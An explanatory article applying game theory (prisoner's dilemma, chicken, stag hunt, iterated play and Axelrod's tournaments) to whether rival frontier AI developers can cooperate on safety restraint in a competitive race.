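# When rival developers can cooperate in a high-stakes technology race

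## What rival developers choose between, and what cooperation means

In a technology race, several developers work on similar products, and the largest reward goes to whoever finishes first or stays ahead. Such races are common in business and often speed up useful inventions. They become dangerous when the technology can do great harm and a developer can move faster by spending less on safety. Every developer may then prefer that all of them be more careful, yet each hurries because it expects the others to. Social scientists call this a collective action problem, meaning that everyone would be better off if everyone cooperated, but each believes it does better by not cooperating.

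The leading present-day case is frontier AI, where a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that by the end of July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development. They wrote that no company could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint they could not safely adopt alone.

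Suppose two equally strong AI companies, A and B, must each choose between restraint and racing. Restraint means developing more slowly or more carefully than a company would if it considered only its own interest and took its rival's behaviour as fixed. Racing means developing as fast as possible and cutting safety work where that saves time. Neither company knows the other's choice when it makes its own.

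Game theory, the mathematical study of such interdependent choices, uses standard letters for what each of the four possible outcomes is worth to a player. T (temptation) is the payoff from racing while the rival shows restraint, and S (the sucker's payoff) is the payoff from showing restraint while the rival races. R (reward) is the payoff when both show restraint, and P (punishment) is the payoff when both race. A company defects if it races while its rival holds back, or if it breaks an agreed limit.

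A choice is dominant if it leaves a player better off than the alternative, whatever the other player does. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and a game can have several. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because neither friend would gain by going to the other shop alone.

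Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, count a company as cooperating if it keeps its investment in safe and responsible development at an acceptable level, even if it still competes with its rivals over research and customers. They admit that a choice between cooperating and not cooperating is a simplification. Companies can invest more or less in safety, they can fall short without meaning to, and rivals may disagree about whether someone has kept an agreement.

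### What rivals might cooperate on

The things rival developers could cooperate on differ mainly in how much a company loses if its rival does not reciprocate. They appear below in rough order, from smallest loss to largest.

- Sharing safety findings. A company that tells its rivals about a flaw or a fix gives up little, provided the finding does not reveal how to build a stronger system. Askell and colleagues warn that results, data and code can be hard to separate from product plans. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks.
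- Common test standards. Companies agree on what to measure before a release, and so accept that a test may embarrass them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body of their own, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).
- Admitting outside evaluators, who see trade secrets and may find something that delays a product. In December 2026 six companies agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of that month, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported.
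- Pausing on a trigger. The companies promise in advance to stop if a stated event occurs, for instance if a model passes a danger threshold. The promise costs little until the event comes, and then possibly a great deal. OpenAI made a one-sided promise of a related kind in 2018: if a safety-conscious project came close to human-level general AI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing and help that project.
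- Limiting pace together, which costs each company some speed every day that the limit lasts.

A company can also slow down without an agreement. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reported that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks while continuing smaller-scale research. If rivals don't follow, the company is restraining itself alone, and its payoff is S.

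### One matrix, four games

Let T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B shows restraint | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A shows restraint | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

These numbers leave out the danger of the technology. We can include it by subtracting an expected disaster loss from both players' payoffs, which is L1 if exactly one of them races and L2 if both do. An expected loss is the size of the disaster times its probability, so if each company would lose 100 units in a disaster, and one company's racing makes a disaster 3 percent likely, L1 is 3. For simplicity, joint restraint carries no such loss. Four pairs of values for L1 and L2 give four different games.

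| L1, L2 | Joint restraint (R) | Racing alone (T − L1) | Restraint alone (S − L1) | Joint racing (P − L2) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1, 3 | 3 | 4 | −1 | −2 | Chicken |
| 3, 3 | 3 | 2 | −3 | −2 | Stag hunt |
| 3, 5 | 3 | 2 | −3 | −4 | Restraint is dominant |

Two comparisons determine which game the companies are in. If the rival shows restraint, a company gets 3 from restraint and 5 − L1 from racing, so restraint is better when L1 exceeds 2. If the rival races, the company gets −L1 from restraint and 1 − L2 from racing, so restraint is better when L2 − L1 exceeds 1. Against a racing rival, the company's choice therefore depends on how much danger its own racing would add, not on the total danger.

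In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is the dominant strategy, and the only equilibrium is for both companies to race, which gives each a payoff of 1 instead of the 3 they would get from joint restraint. Trust does not help, because a company that is certain its rival will hold back still gets 2 more by racing. To cooperate, the companies must either change the payoffs or interact repeatedly, so that their current choices affect later ones.

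Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses face. It has two equilibria in which each company makes a definite choice, and in both, one company races while the other holds back. Joint racing is the worst outcome for both, so one has to give way, but each would prefer that the other did and so has a reason to look as if it will never yield. Joint restraint is unstable because either company could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by racing.

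Two hunters in a stag hunt can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. When two companies face this kind of choice, joint restraint and joint racing are both equilibria, and both companies prefer joint restraint. Neither has to sacrifice anything to maintain it, but each needs enough confidence that the other will hold back too.

With losses of (3, 5), restraint is the dominant choice, a situation game theorists call harmony. To choose restraint, a company needs only a correct view of the danger, without any trust or agreement. If it wrongly believes that both losses are zero, it will race as though it were in a prisoner's dilemma.

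Much of the dispute about AI races is over which of these rows applies. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that choose between a baseline and an accelerated pace towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking on most tasks. They find that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived downsides of AGI outweigh the advantage of being first, though the countries may still accelerate. In the matrix, this corresponds to L1 rising above 2, the value of T − R, which is the gain from racing against a restrained rival. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states are already past that point and face a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt.

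*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the probability of disaster exceeds W/(W + D). Here W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss in a disaster, both measured against a world where nobody builds the system. The threshold is 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50 percent if the two are equal in size. The post gives disaster the same probability whether one side builds or both do, which amounts to L1 = L2, so the game is never chicken. In a reply to a reader, the writer grants that restraint can become dominant if the loser's system could also cause a disaster, which is the case where L2 is well above L1.

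Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that a disaster that strikes all players alike deters nobody, however large it is, because it appears in everyone's payoff and cancels out when a player compares deploying with waiting. This result is much gloomier than that of Abraham and colleagues because Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival's acceleration is the default. His assumption limits the matrix to the column where B races. There, with L1 = L2, racing beats restraint by 1 whether the shared loss is 3 or 3,000. Which result applies therefore depends on whether a company can still treat its rival's choice as open.

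Roussel and colleagues, in a preprint about states rather than firms, use the same two comparisons but let one player be ahead. The frontrunner can then prefer to pause while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake, a situation that a matrix with equal players cannot represent.

Factors other than disaster can also change the payoffs. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. They lower P to 1 to reflect the risks of a joint race, and then T to 3 because the winner may not gain lasting dominance over the loser. Racing is then no longer dominant. But this result depends on T and R being exactly equal, so any extra gain from racing alone would undo it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to focus on the order of the payoffs rather than the numbers.

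All of these games assume that joint restraint is better than joint racing, but that isn't always true. In the race game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a single round has T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. Game theorists call this order deadlock, because both players prefer joint racing to joint restraint and so have no reason to cooperate. Over the whole game, two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each before accounting for the risk of disaster. Joint restraint therefore becomes better only when that risk exceeds about 13 percent.

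The same companies may also be in different games at once, depending on what they are trying to agree on. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship to chicken and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. If that is right, an agreement on common tests mostly requires assurance that rivals will use them too, while a joint limit on pace requires something that changes the payoffs.

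### How much confidence a stag hunt takes

Let p be the probability that A gives to B's restraint, and let T, P and S now stand for the payoffs after the disaster loss. Restraint gives A an expected payoff of pR + (1 − p)S, and racing gives pT + (1 − p)P. Restraint is at least as good when

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S),

that is, when

p ≥ (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

P − S is what A loses by holding back when B races, and R − T is what A gains by holding back when B does too. For losses of (3, 3), both differences are 1 and the threshold is 0.5, so A should hold back if it thinks B is at least as likely to hold back as to race.

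The threshold falls as the danger grows. If L1 and L2 both equal L, and L is above 2, the threshold is 1/(L − 1), which is two thirds when L is 2.5, a quarter when L is 5, and a tenth when L is 11. When L is just above 2, where the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma, the threshold is close to 1. An agreement there is feasible in principle but works only if each company is almost certain that the other will cooperate. The LessWrong post accordingly calls verification and assurance the hard part.

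In chicken, the inequality is reversed. With losses of (1, 3), restraint is worthwhile only if p is at most 0.5, because a company that is confident its rival will show restraint does better by exploiting that restraint.

### Five factors that favour restraint

In 2019, Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, used the same inequality to identify five factors that make cooperation more likely, each corresponding to a term in the matrix. The illustrations come from OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a short companion to their paper.

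| Factor | Change in the matrix | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | Companies disclose what they invest in safety and commit publicly to a standard |
| Shared upside | R rises | Fraud and risk staff from different firms meet to exchange methods |
| Low exposure | S rises | EU rules require lead-free solder, so a maker that keeps using lead takes no EU sales from those that comply |
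| Low advantage | T falls | A USB connector that departs from the standard fits few devices |
| Shared downside | P falls | After the Three Mile Island accident, US nuclear operators created and funded a joint inspection body |

The factors differ in strength, and how much each one matters depends on the starting payoffs. In the stag hunt above, raising R or lowering T by one unit reduces the required confidence from a half to a third. Raising S or lowering P by one unit reduces it to zero, because a company then loses nothing by holding back against a racer. Protecting companies from being left behind therefore does more to encourage cooperation here than an equal increase in the reward for mutual cooperation.

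Askell and colleagues point out that expectations matter as well as facts, so evidence about how AI systems fail can lower the P that developers expect by correcting their beliefs. Nobody would want to lower P by making a joint race more destructive than it is. The factors also affect one another. If two companies are close together at the front, each has more to gain from defecting and knows the other does too, so T rises and p falls. Trust can build on itself or collapse in the same way.

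In games like chicken, more trust reduces the incentive to cooperate, an exception that Askell and colleagues mention only in their notes. A public promise of restraint may reassure a rival in a stag hunt but tempt it to race in chicken. Before companies try to build trust, they need some idea of whether a company would gain by racing while its rivals hold back.

### Do customers, courts and regulators already secure enough safety?

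A fair objection is that ordinary business pressures already encourage restraint. OpenAI concedes that people would not pay much for a car without working brakes, and a company known for dangerous products loses sales and invites lawsuits. These pressures make racing less profitable and careful work more profitable. If they were strong enough, they would make restraint the dominant strategy in any of these games. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, and they have not abandoned safety to do so.

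Askell and colleagues reply that in established industries, regulation, self-regulation, liability and market pressure together make companies bear much of the cost of their failures. The safety of drugs therefore doesn't prove that pressure from customers is enough to make products safe. They expect each of these forces to be weaker in AI.

Customers can punish a developer for an unsafe product only if they can tell it is unsafe. A buyer cannot inspect a complex model for safety, and even its developer may misjudge it. Buyers could learn from accidents, but that works poorly if an accident may be irreversible. Much of the harm may also fall on people who didn't buy the product. Askell and colleagues cite a recall of over 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles for a possible brake fault, which could endanger pedestrians as well as drivers, and they expect such effects on third parties to be widespread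 with AI.

Liability works poorly for several kinds of harm. Some, such as a general loss of trust in online sources, are too diffuse to trace to one company. Others would fall on future generations, who cannot sue. Still others could exceed what a company or its insurer can pay, and a company has little financial reason to fear damages beyond its own worth.

Regulators often lack the detailed technical knowledge they need, so their rules may be too strict or too lax. Companies can move to another country, and rules written in reaction to accidents may come too late. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (De Neufville, 2021), which summarises a review by De Neufville and Seth Baum, likewise concludes that no single approach, whether regulation, markets or self-organisation, can solve every such problem.

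These arguments come from economic theory and other industries, and they do not measure how much AI companies underinvest in safety. One premise is also dated, because there was hardly any law aimed at AI in 2019 and the EU has since passed its AI Act. The objection about customers remains strong for defects that buyers notice and suffer from themselves, such as an unreliable product, but it is weak for rare disasters that harm everyone, which are the losses L1 and L2 represent.

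Sudden leaps in progress would further weaken the pressure from customers, courts and regulators, because a company that pulled years ahead could profit from its lead before they had time to respond. Rivals who expect to meet again have reasons to hold back, and Askell and colleagues add that very rapid progress would remove some of those reasons by making the race more like a single encounter than a series of them.

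## Repeated dealings and Axelrod's tournaments

In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If the players expect to meet again, each can make its later cooperation depend on what the other does now, so a player who defects now may lose more in later rounds than it gains in this one. This repeated version is called the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Let the payoffs in each round again be T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The iterated game also requires 2R to exceed T + S, as it does here (6 against 5). Otherwise the players could do at least as well by taking turns to exploit each other as by cooperating.

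### When the future outweighs the temptation

The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to next round's payoff relative to this round's. It is below 1 because players usually prefer a payoff now to the same payoff later, and because the relationship may end before the next round. If a player values next round's payoff at 95 percent of this round's, and there is a 90 percent chance of a next round, δ is 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855. A payoff of x in every round is then worth x + δx + δ²x + …, which adds up to x/(1 − δ).

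Suppose B plays grim trigger, which means that it cooperates until A defects and never cooperates again afterwards. If A always cooperates, it gets R in every round. If A defects, it gets T once and can then do no better than P. Cooperation is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ),

that is, when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Defection gains A T − R once but loses A R − P in every later round. With the standard payoffs, the threshold for δ is 2/4, or 1/2. At δ = 0.9, lasting cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. At δ = 0.4, cooperation is worth 5 and defection about 5.7, so A defects.

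Tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, punishes more mildly. A player who defects once and then returns to cooperation suffers a single round of retaliation. This opens up another way to exploit it. A can defect in the first round, cooperate in the second, defect in the third and so on, which brings T, S, T, S and is worth (T + δS)/(1 − δ²). That is no better than steady cooperation when

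δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S),

which is 2/3 with the standard payoffs. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, proved that permanent defection and this alternation are the only two deviations anyone has to check. Tit for tat remembers one move, so if neither of these beats cooperation, no other strategy does. Two tit-for-tat players are therefore in equilibrium when δ is at least as large as both thresholds. At δ = 0.6, alternating against tit for tat is worth 7.8, cooperating 7.5 and always defecting 6.5, so grim trigger would deter a player whom tit for tat would not. If δ reflects only the chance of another round, 2/3 means that the players can expect to meet three times on average, which is not a demanding requirement.

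Grim trigger's threat is also more credible than tit-for-tat's. Once both players expect permanent defection, neither gains by cooperating alone, so both will carry out the punishment. Under tit-for-tat, if one player defects by mistake, the other gets T, S, T, S by retaliating and R in every round by letting the mistake pass. Letting it pass is better for any δ above 2/3, so the patience that stops players from defecting first also gives them a reason not to retaliate.

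Repeated play does not sustain cooperation if both players know which round is the last. In that round they have no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Because they will defect in the last round whatever happens before it, neither has a reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Cooperation therefore requires uncertainty about when the relationship will end.

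### Too many equilibria

Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce, provided each player gets more than it could secure against a hostile opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure P, which is 1 here, by defecting, so any feasible combination in which both players average more than 1 qualifies.

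Some of these outcomes are unfair. For example, A might defect in every fourth round while B always cooperates. A would then average 3.5 per round and B 2.25, and B would accept this if the alternative were permanent defection, which pays 1. Patient players may therefore agree that cooperation is worthwhile but disagree about its terms.

Permanent defection by both players is also an equilibrium, however high δ is, because a player who cooperates with someone who will never reciprocate gets S instead of P. So a long shared future is not enough by itself to get cooperation started.

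Axelrod showed that a small group of cooperators can invade a population of defectors. Suppose almost everyone always defects, δ is 0.9, and a few newcomers play tit for tat. Two defectors get 10 each over the whole game. A newcomer gets 9 against a defector, because it loses the first round, but 30 against another newcomer. If a share p of its dealings is with other newcomers, it does better than the defectors when 30p + 9(1 − p) exceeds 10, which requires p to be above 1/21, or about 5 percent. With δ at 0.5, p has to be above 1/5. A population of tit-for-tat players that is safe against a single defector is also safe against a group of them, because defectors gain nothing from meeting one another.

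### The two tournaments

The folk theorem does not determine which strategy a player should choose, since the best reply depends on what the other player does. The best reply to permanent defection is to defect, while a patient player facing grim trigger should cooperate. To learn how to play well against a variety of opponents, Axelrod, an American political scientist, asked game theorists to send him computer programs that would play the game, and ran them against one another. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) reported the first tournament, and *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) reported the second, whose entrants had read an analysis of the first.

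Every program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that chose at random. The ranking depended on average points per game, not on the number of opponents a program outscored.

| | First tournament | Second tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 14, plus the random program | 62, plus the random program |
| Moves per game | 200 | 63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 (average 151) |
| What entrants knew about the ending | The exact length | A 0.346 percent chance of ending after each move |
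| Winner | Tit for tat, 504.5 points | Tit for tat, 434.7 points |
| Runner-up | 500.4 points | 433.9 points |
| Score if both always cooperate | 600 | 453 |

Anatol Rapoport, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, submitted tit for tat to both tournaments, and it was the simplest entry in each. In the second tournament, the announced ending rule corresponds to a δ of 0.99654, far above either threshold. Axelrod drew five game lengths in advance and used them for every pair, rather than drawing lots after each move.

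Axelrod then simulated a series of further tournaments, in which each program's share of the population grew or shrank in proportion to its score against the current mix. By the fiftieth generation, most programs from the bottom third of the ranking had almost vanished. One entry, by Paul Harrington, gained ground for about 200 generations by exploiting weak programs, then declined as those programs disappeared, and had died out by the thousandth generation. Tit for tat led throughout and was still growing fastest at the end.

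Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to four properties. One was being nice, which means never defecting first. In the first tournament, the top eight programs were all nice, apart from some defections in the last few moves. They scored between 472 and 504, while the best of the other programs scored 401. In the second tournament, 14 of the top 15 programs were nice, compared with one of the bottom 15.

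Nice programs also had to be provocable, meaning that they answered an unprovoked defection promptly. Tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, and it came 24th. One opponent, a program called Tester, defected at the start and then in every other round against programs that did not retaliate. Tester never defected twice in a row, so tit for two tats never responded.

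A forgiving program returns to cooperation after it has retaliated. Grim trigger, which never does, came seventh in the first tournament with 473 points. James Friedman, an economist who had published an early proof of a version of the folk theorem, had submitted it. The clearest example of the harm from too little forgiveness is a game between tit for tat and Joss, a variant that defected after 10 percent of the other side's cooperative moves. Joss defected on the sixth move, and the two programs then took turns retaliating. After Joss made a second unprovoked defection on move 25, both programs defected on every move until move 200. Joss won by 241 to 236, but each could have scored 600 if both had cooperated throughout.

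The last property is clarity, which means that opponents can work out how a strategy behaves. A program that adapts to its opponent soon detects that tit for tat copies the other player's last move, and then does best by cooperating. A complicated strategy may look random to such a program, which then has no reason to cooperate.

### Would tit for tat win under other rules?

*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reanalysed the scores of the first tournament and concluded that its winner depended on the format, the criterion of success and the payoffs. Amnon Rapoport had co-written the program that came sixth in 1980, which used a different method from Anatol Rapoport's entry.

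To vary the format, they split the 15 programs into three groups of five, had the group winners play a final, and repeated this for all 756,756 possible divisions. Tit for tat reached the final more often than any other program but won only 11 percent of the tournaments. The entry by Nicholas Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi won 30 percent, and the one by William Stein and Amnon Rapoport won almost 25 percent. Finalists were mostly nice programs that cooperated with each other almost throughout, so a few points could decide the outcome. The two entries that won more often than tit for tat each beat it by 600 to 595, exactly the score from defecting only in the last two of 200 moves. Their advantage therefore probably came from knowing when the game would end, which programs in the second tournament could not know. The top eight programs, all nice, still won 99.7 percent of the finals.

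The reanalysis also ranked programs by the number of opponents they outscored. By that measure tit for tat comes last, with no wins, because it never defects more often than its opponent. Rapoport and colleagues point out that sports leagues usually count wins, and that rankings by wins and by points were unrelated in the first tournament. In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs, the correlation was −0.45. However, counting wins makes it a different game, one for players who care about being ahead and not about how much they get. Joss beat tit for tat but got only two fifths of the points that mutual cooperation would have earned it, which is a poor result for a player who wants the most for itself.

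The thresholds for δ depend on the payoffs. Rapoport and colleagues discuss a matrix with T = 50, R = 1, P = −1 and S = −50, for which both thresholds are 49/51, or about 0.96, instead of 1/2 and 2/3. They suspect that tit for tat would not win a tournament with even more extreme payoffs, and they cite simulations by Tobias Kretz in which different payoff matrices produced different winners.

The most damaging point is that the result depended on which programs took part. In the first tournament, two low-scoring programs, which Axelrod called kingmakers, largely decided the order of the leading ones. One of the two, by Leslie Downing, estimated how its opponent responded to cooperation and to defection, but it began by defecting twice. Tit for tat was one of only two nice programs whose replies steered it back towards cooperation. If Downing's program had started with a more hopeful assumption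 about its opponents, it would have won, with 542 points.

Ken Binmore, a game theorist and economist, raised a broader objection in a 1998 review of one of Axelrod's later books. He argued that theorists had known since the folk theorem that reciprocity could support cooperation. Many strategies can do this, and he argued that the simulations gave no general reason to single out tit for tat, because the result depended on which strategies were present at the start. Binmore did credit Axelrod with drawing attention to evolution as a way a population might settle on one of many equilibria.

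### What a single mistake does

Axelrod's programs always carried out the move they chose. Real players make mistakes, and a firm may also misread what its rival did. Two tit-for-tat players handle both kinds of error badly.

Suppose each intended move has a small chance of coming out wrong. The players start by cooperating. One slip by A makes B retaliate, then A retaliates for that, and the two alternate between exploiting and being exploited. They stay there until the next slip, which is equally likely to restore mutual cooperation or to bring mutual defection. From mutual defection, another slip leads back to the alternation. In a long game the pair therefore spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection. The average payoff is

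¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25,

which is what two players would get by tossing coins. Making errors rarer does not raise this long-run average. It only lengthens the time the players spend in each condition, so the damage is small in a game that ends before the first few slips.

Generous tit for tat fixes this fault by sometimes cooperating after the other player defects. In 1992 simulations by the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, defectors took over first, then strategies close to tit for tat displaced them, and finally more generous strategies replaced tit for tat. A player who forgives too often can be exploited. For very patient players, the highest safe probability of forgiving is one minus the larger of the two thresholds derived above, which is 1/3 with the standard payoffs. At that rate, the retaliation after a slip usually ends within a few rounds.

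In 1993 Nowak and Sigmund proposed a different remedy, win-stay, lose-shift. A player repeats its last move if that move brought T or R, and changes it if it brought P or S. Suppose two such players, A and B, are cooperating and A defects by mistake. A gets T and defects again, while B gets S and switches to defection. Both now get P, so both switch back, and cooperation resumes after two bad rounds. The strategy also exploits unconditional cooperators, because a player who defects by mistake against one gets T and keeps defecting. This stops unconditional cooperators from spreading through a population and leaving it open to later defectors.

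Win-stay, lose-shift is weak against a persistent defector. It tries cooperation again every second round, so the defector collects T and P alternately. To deter that, δ has to be at least (T − R)/(R − P). With the standard payoffs this is exactly 1, which no player with a discount factor below 1 can meet. If T were 4.5, a δ of 0.75 would be enough. Nowak and Sigmund claim in their article's title that win-stay, lose-shift outperforms tit for tat, but how far this holds depends on the payoffs and the number of persistent defectors.

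### Extortion and why it doesn't last

In 2012 the computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson showed that a player who looks only at the previous round can choose its probabilities of cooperating so that the two players' long-run average payoffs obey a fixed linear relation, whatever the opponent does. They called such strategies zero-determinant strategies, after a step in the proof where a determinant equals zero.

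An extortionate version forces the relation

(A's average − P) = χ × (B's average − P), with χ greater than 1.

A's average gain over the mutual-defection payoff is χ times B's. For χ = 3 and the standard payoffs, A can do this by cooperating with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after B alone defected, 7/26 after A alone defected, and 0 after mutual defection. If B cares only about its own payoff, its best reply is to cooperate every time. B then averages 1.91, more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection, while A averages 3.73.

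A's difficulty is that other players use strategies too. When two extortioners meet, each must end up with χ times the other's surplus, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero, so they get 1 each. Tit for tat also holds an extortioner to 1, because it keeps the two players' long-run averages equal. Two cooperators get 3 each. In an evolving population, a successful strategy becomes more common and meets copies of itself more often, so extortion earns less as it spreads. Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze reached this result in 2013, in an article whose title ends with the words "winning is not everything". Extortion works best when the partner adapts to the extortioner but the extortioner does not adapt in return.

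The same mathematics also yields generous strategies, in which the player bears the larger share of any shortfall from mutual cooperation. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) added the entries from a 2012 tournament to Axelrod's original field, and one of these generous strategies came first. Generous tit for tat came third and tit for tat fourth. The other zero-determinant strategies were scattered through the ranking.

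### Larger fields

Knight and colleagues mainly set out to rerun the second tournament with the original programs, whose code from the 1980s survives. They played the tournament 25,000 times, where Axelrod had played it once, and tit for tat won about 63 percent of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, third in the original ranking, won about 31 percent. It resembles tit for tat but can break out of cycles of retaliation, and every 25 moves it checks whether its opponent looks random or persistently hostile. The program that had come second in 1980 fell to twelfth, possibly because of a fault in its code.

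They next added newcomers from a library of 209 other strategies. Tit for tat won 85 percent of the tournaments with one newcomer and 75 percent with four. When all 272 strategies played together, it finished outside the top 16. Borufsen's program, in sixteenth place, was the best of the original entries. Most of the leading places went to strategies that Knight and several of the same colleagues had trained by computer for a 2017 paper, *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. In that paper's tournament, which had 176 strategies and was repeated 50,000 times, tit for tat never won.

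Errors changed the ranking again. When each move had a 1 percent chance of coming out wrong, cooperation among the original entries fell from 75 to 65 percent of moves, and Borufsen's program finished ahead of tit for tat. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is somewhat unfair, because the 1980 entrants had no reason to prepare for errors. But some had built in more safeguards than they needed, and one of their programs came third in the field of 272 when the error rate was 5 percent.

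*Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments of different kinds and found none that did well across all of them. Axelrod had advised players not to envy an opponent's success and not to be too clever. In newer research, Knight and colleagues instead endorse principles under which players should be a little envious, may be clever, and should adjust to how cooperative the others are.

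### What the tournaments establish

Self-interested players with no authority above them can do well by cooperating with those who cooperate and retaliating against those who don't. That general finding has held up, but tit for tat is not the best strategy for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and Axelrod's first theorem shows that no strategy is best when the future matters enough. The winners in the field of 272 were less gentle than tit for tat and took advantage of weak opponents, yet they cooperated strongly with one another, and most cooperated in 70 to 80 percent of all their moves.

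The tournaments are weaker evidence that cooperation will arise without help. More than half of the entries in the second tournament were nice, and the people who wrote them had already read that nice programs did well. Tit for tat therefore met many programs designed with it in mind. A player surrounded by defectors would need the cluster of like-minded partners that Axelrod described, and the tournaments don't show how often such clusters form.

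## Why the tournament lessons carry over poorly to a race

In Axelrod's tournaments, only memory carried over from one move to the next. A program that had lost to the same opponent ten times faced the same payoffs on the eleventh move as on the first. Developers in a race, by contrast, keep what they gain. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed between zero and one at every moment, and a firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A firm that pauses loses none of its capability, but a rival that races in the meantime keeps the capability it adds.

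| In the tournaments | In a race between developers | Consequence for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Many rounds of equal size | A few large steps among many small ones | One step may be worth more than all the later cooperation a defector would lose |
| Fixed payoffs | Payoffs that change with capability and with the size of the market | Restraint that pays this year may not pay next year |
| Each player sees the other's move at once | Rivals may notice a change of pace late | A defector gains for longer before anyone responds |
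| Nobody can win outright | One developer may gain a lasting lead | A defector may escape punishment |
| Nobody drops out | Developers can fail, sell themselves or fall too far behind to matter | The shared future that made cooperation worthwhile may disappear |
| Two players at a time | Several rivals at once | Racing to punish one defector also hurts those who held back |
| Retaliation is always possible | A developer that has fallen behind may lack the chips, staff or money to respond | The threat of retaliation loses force |

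A decisive lead weakens reciprocity more than late detection or additional rivals do, because it can remove the punishment for defecting altogether. Punishment that comes late, or that also harms bystanders when there are several rivals, still does the defector some harm. Axelrod avoided harm to bystanders by having each player meet the others one at a time.

### A prize that ends the game

Suppose B plays grim trigger. Let each defection by A have probability q of winning a prize V and ending the game. If the attempt fails, both companies race from the next round on. Restraint is at least as good for A when

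R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + qV + (1 − q)δP/(1 − δ).

Only the right side differs from the ordinary iterated game. A still gets T immediately, but it then wins V with probability q and gets P in every later round only if it doesn't win. With the standard payoffs and δ = 0.9, restraint is again worth 30, and defection is worth 14 when q is 0. When q is 0.2, defection is worth 12.2 + 0.2V, so restraint is worth at least as much only if V is at most 89. The limit on V falls to 41 when q is 0.5 and to 25 when a single defection is certain to win. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for the AI industry.

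In the formula, A has only one chance at the prize. If the joint race can also produce a winner, with probability q in each round and each company equally likely to win, the limits on V drop from 89 to about 49 and from 41 to about 34. Retaliation deters less because a company that starts a race still has an even chance of winning it.

In the ordinary iterated game, players who are patient enough can always sustain cooperation. This stops being true if the prize is permanent, because a company that cares more about the distant future puts more value on both lasting cooperation and lasting dominance. Suppose the winner gets v in every later round instead of a lump sum. As δ approaches 1, the condition for restraint becomes R ≥ qv + (1 − q)P. However patient A is, v can then be at most 11 when q is 0.2, and at most 5 when q is 0.5.

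A larger prize does not necessarily make the racers better off. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a critical market size above which firms expect to lose from achieving AGI but race anyway. Below that size, they expect to gain.

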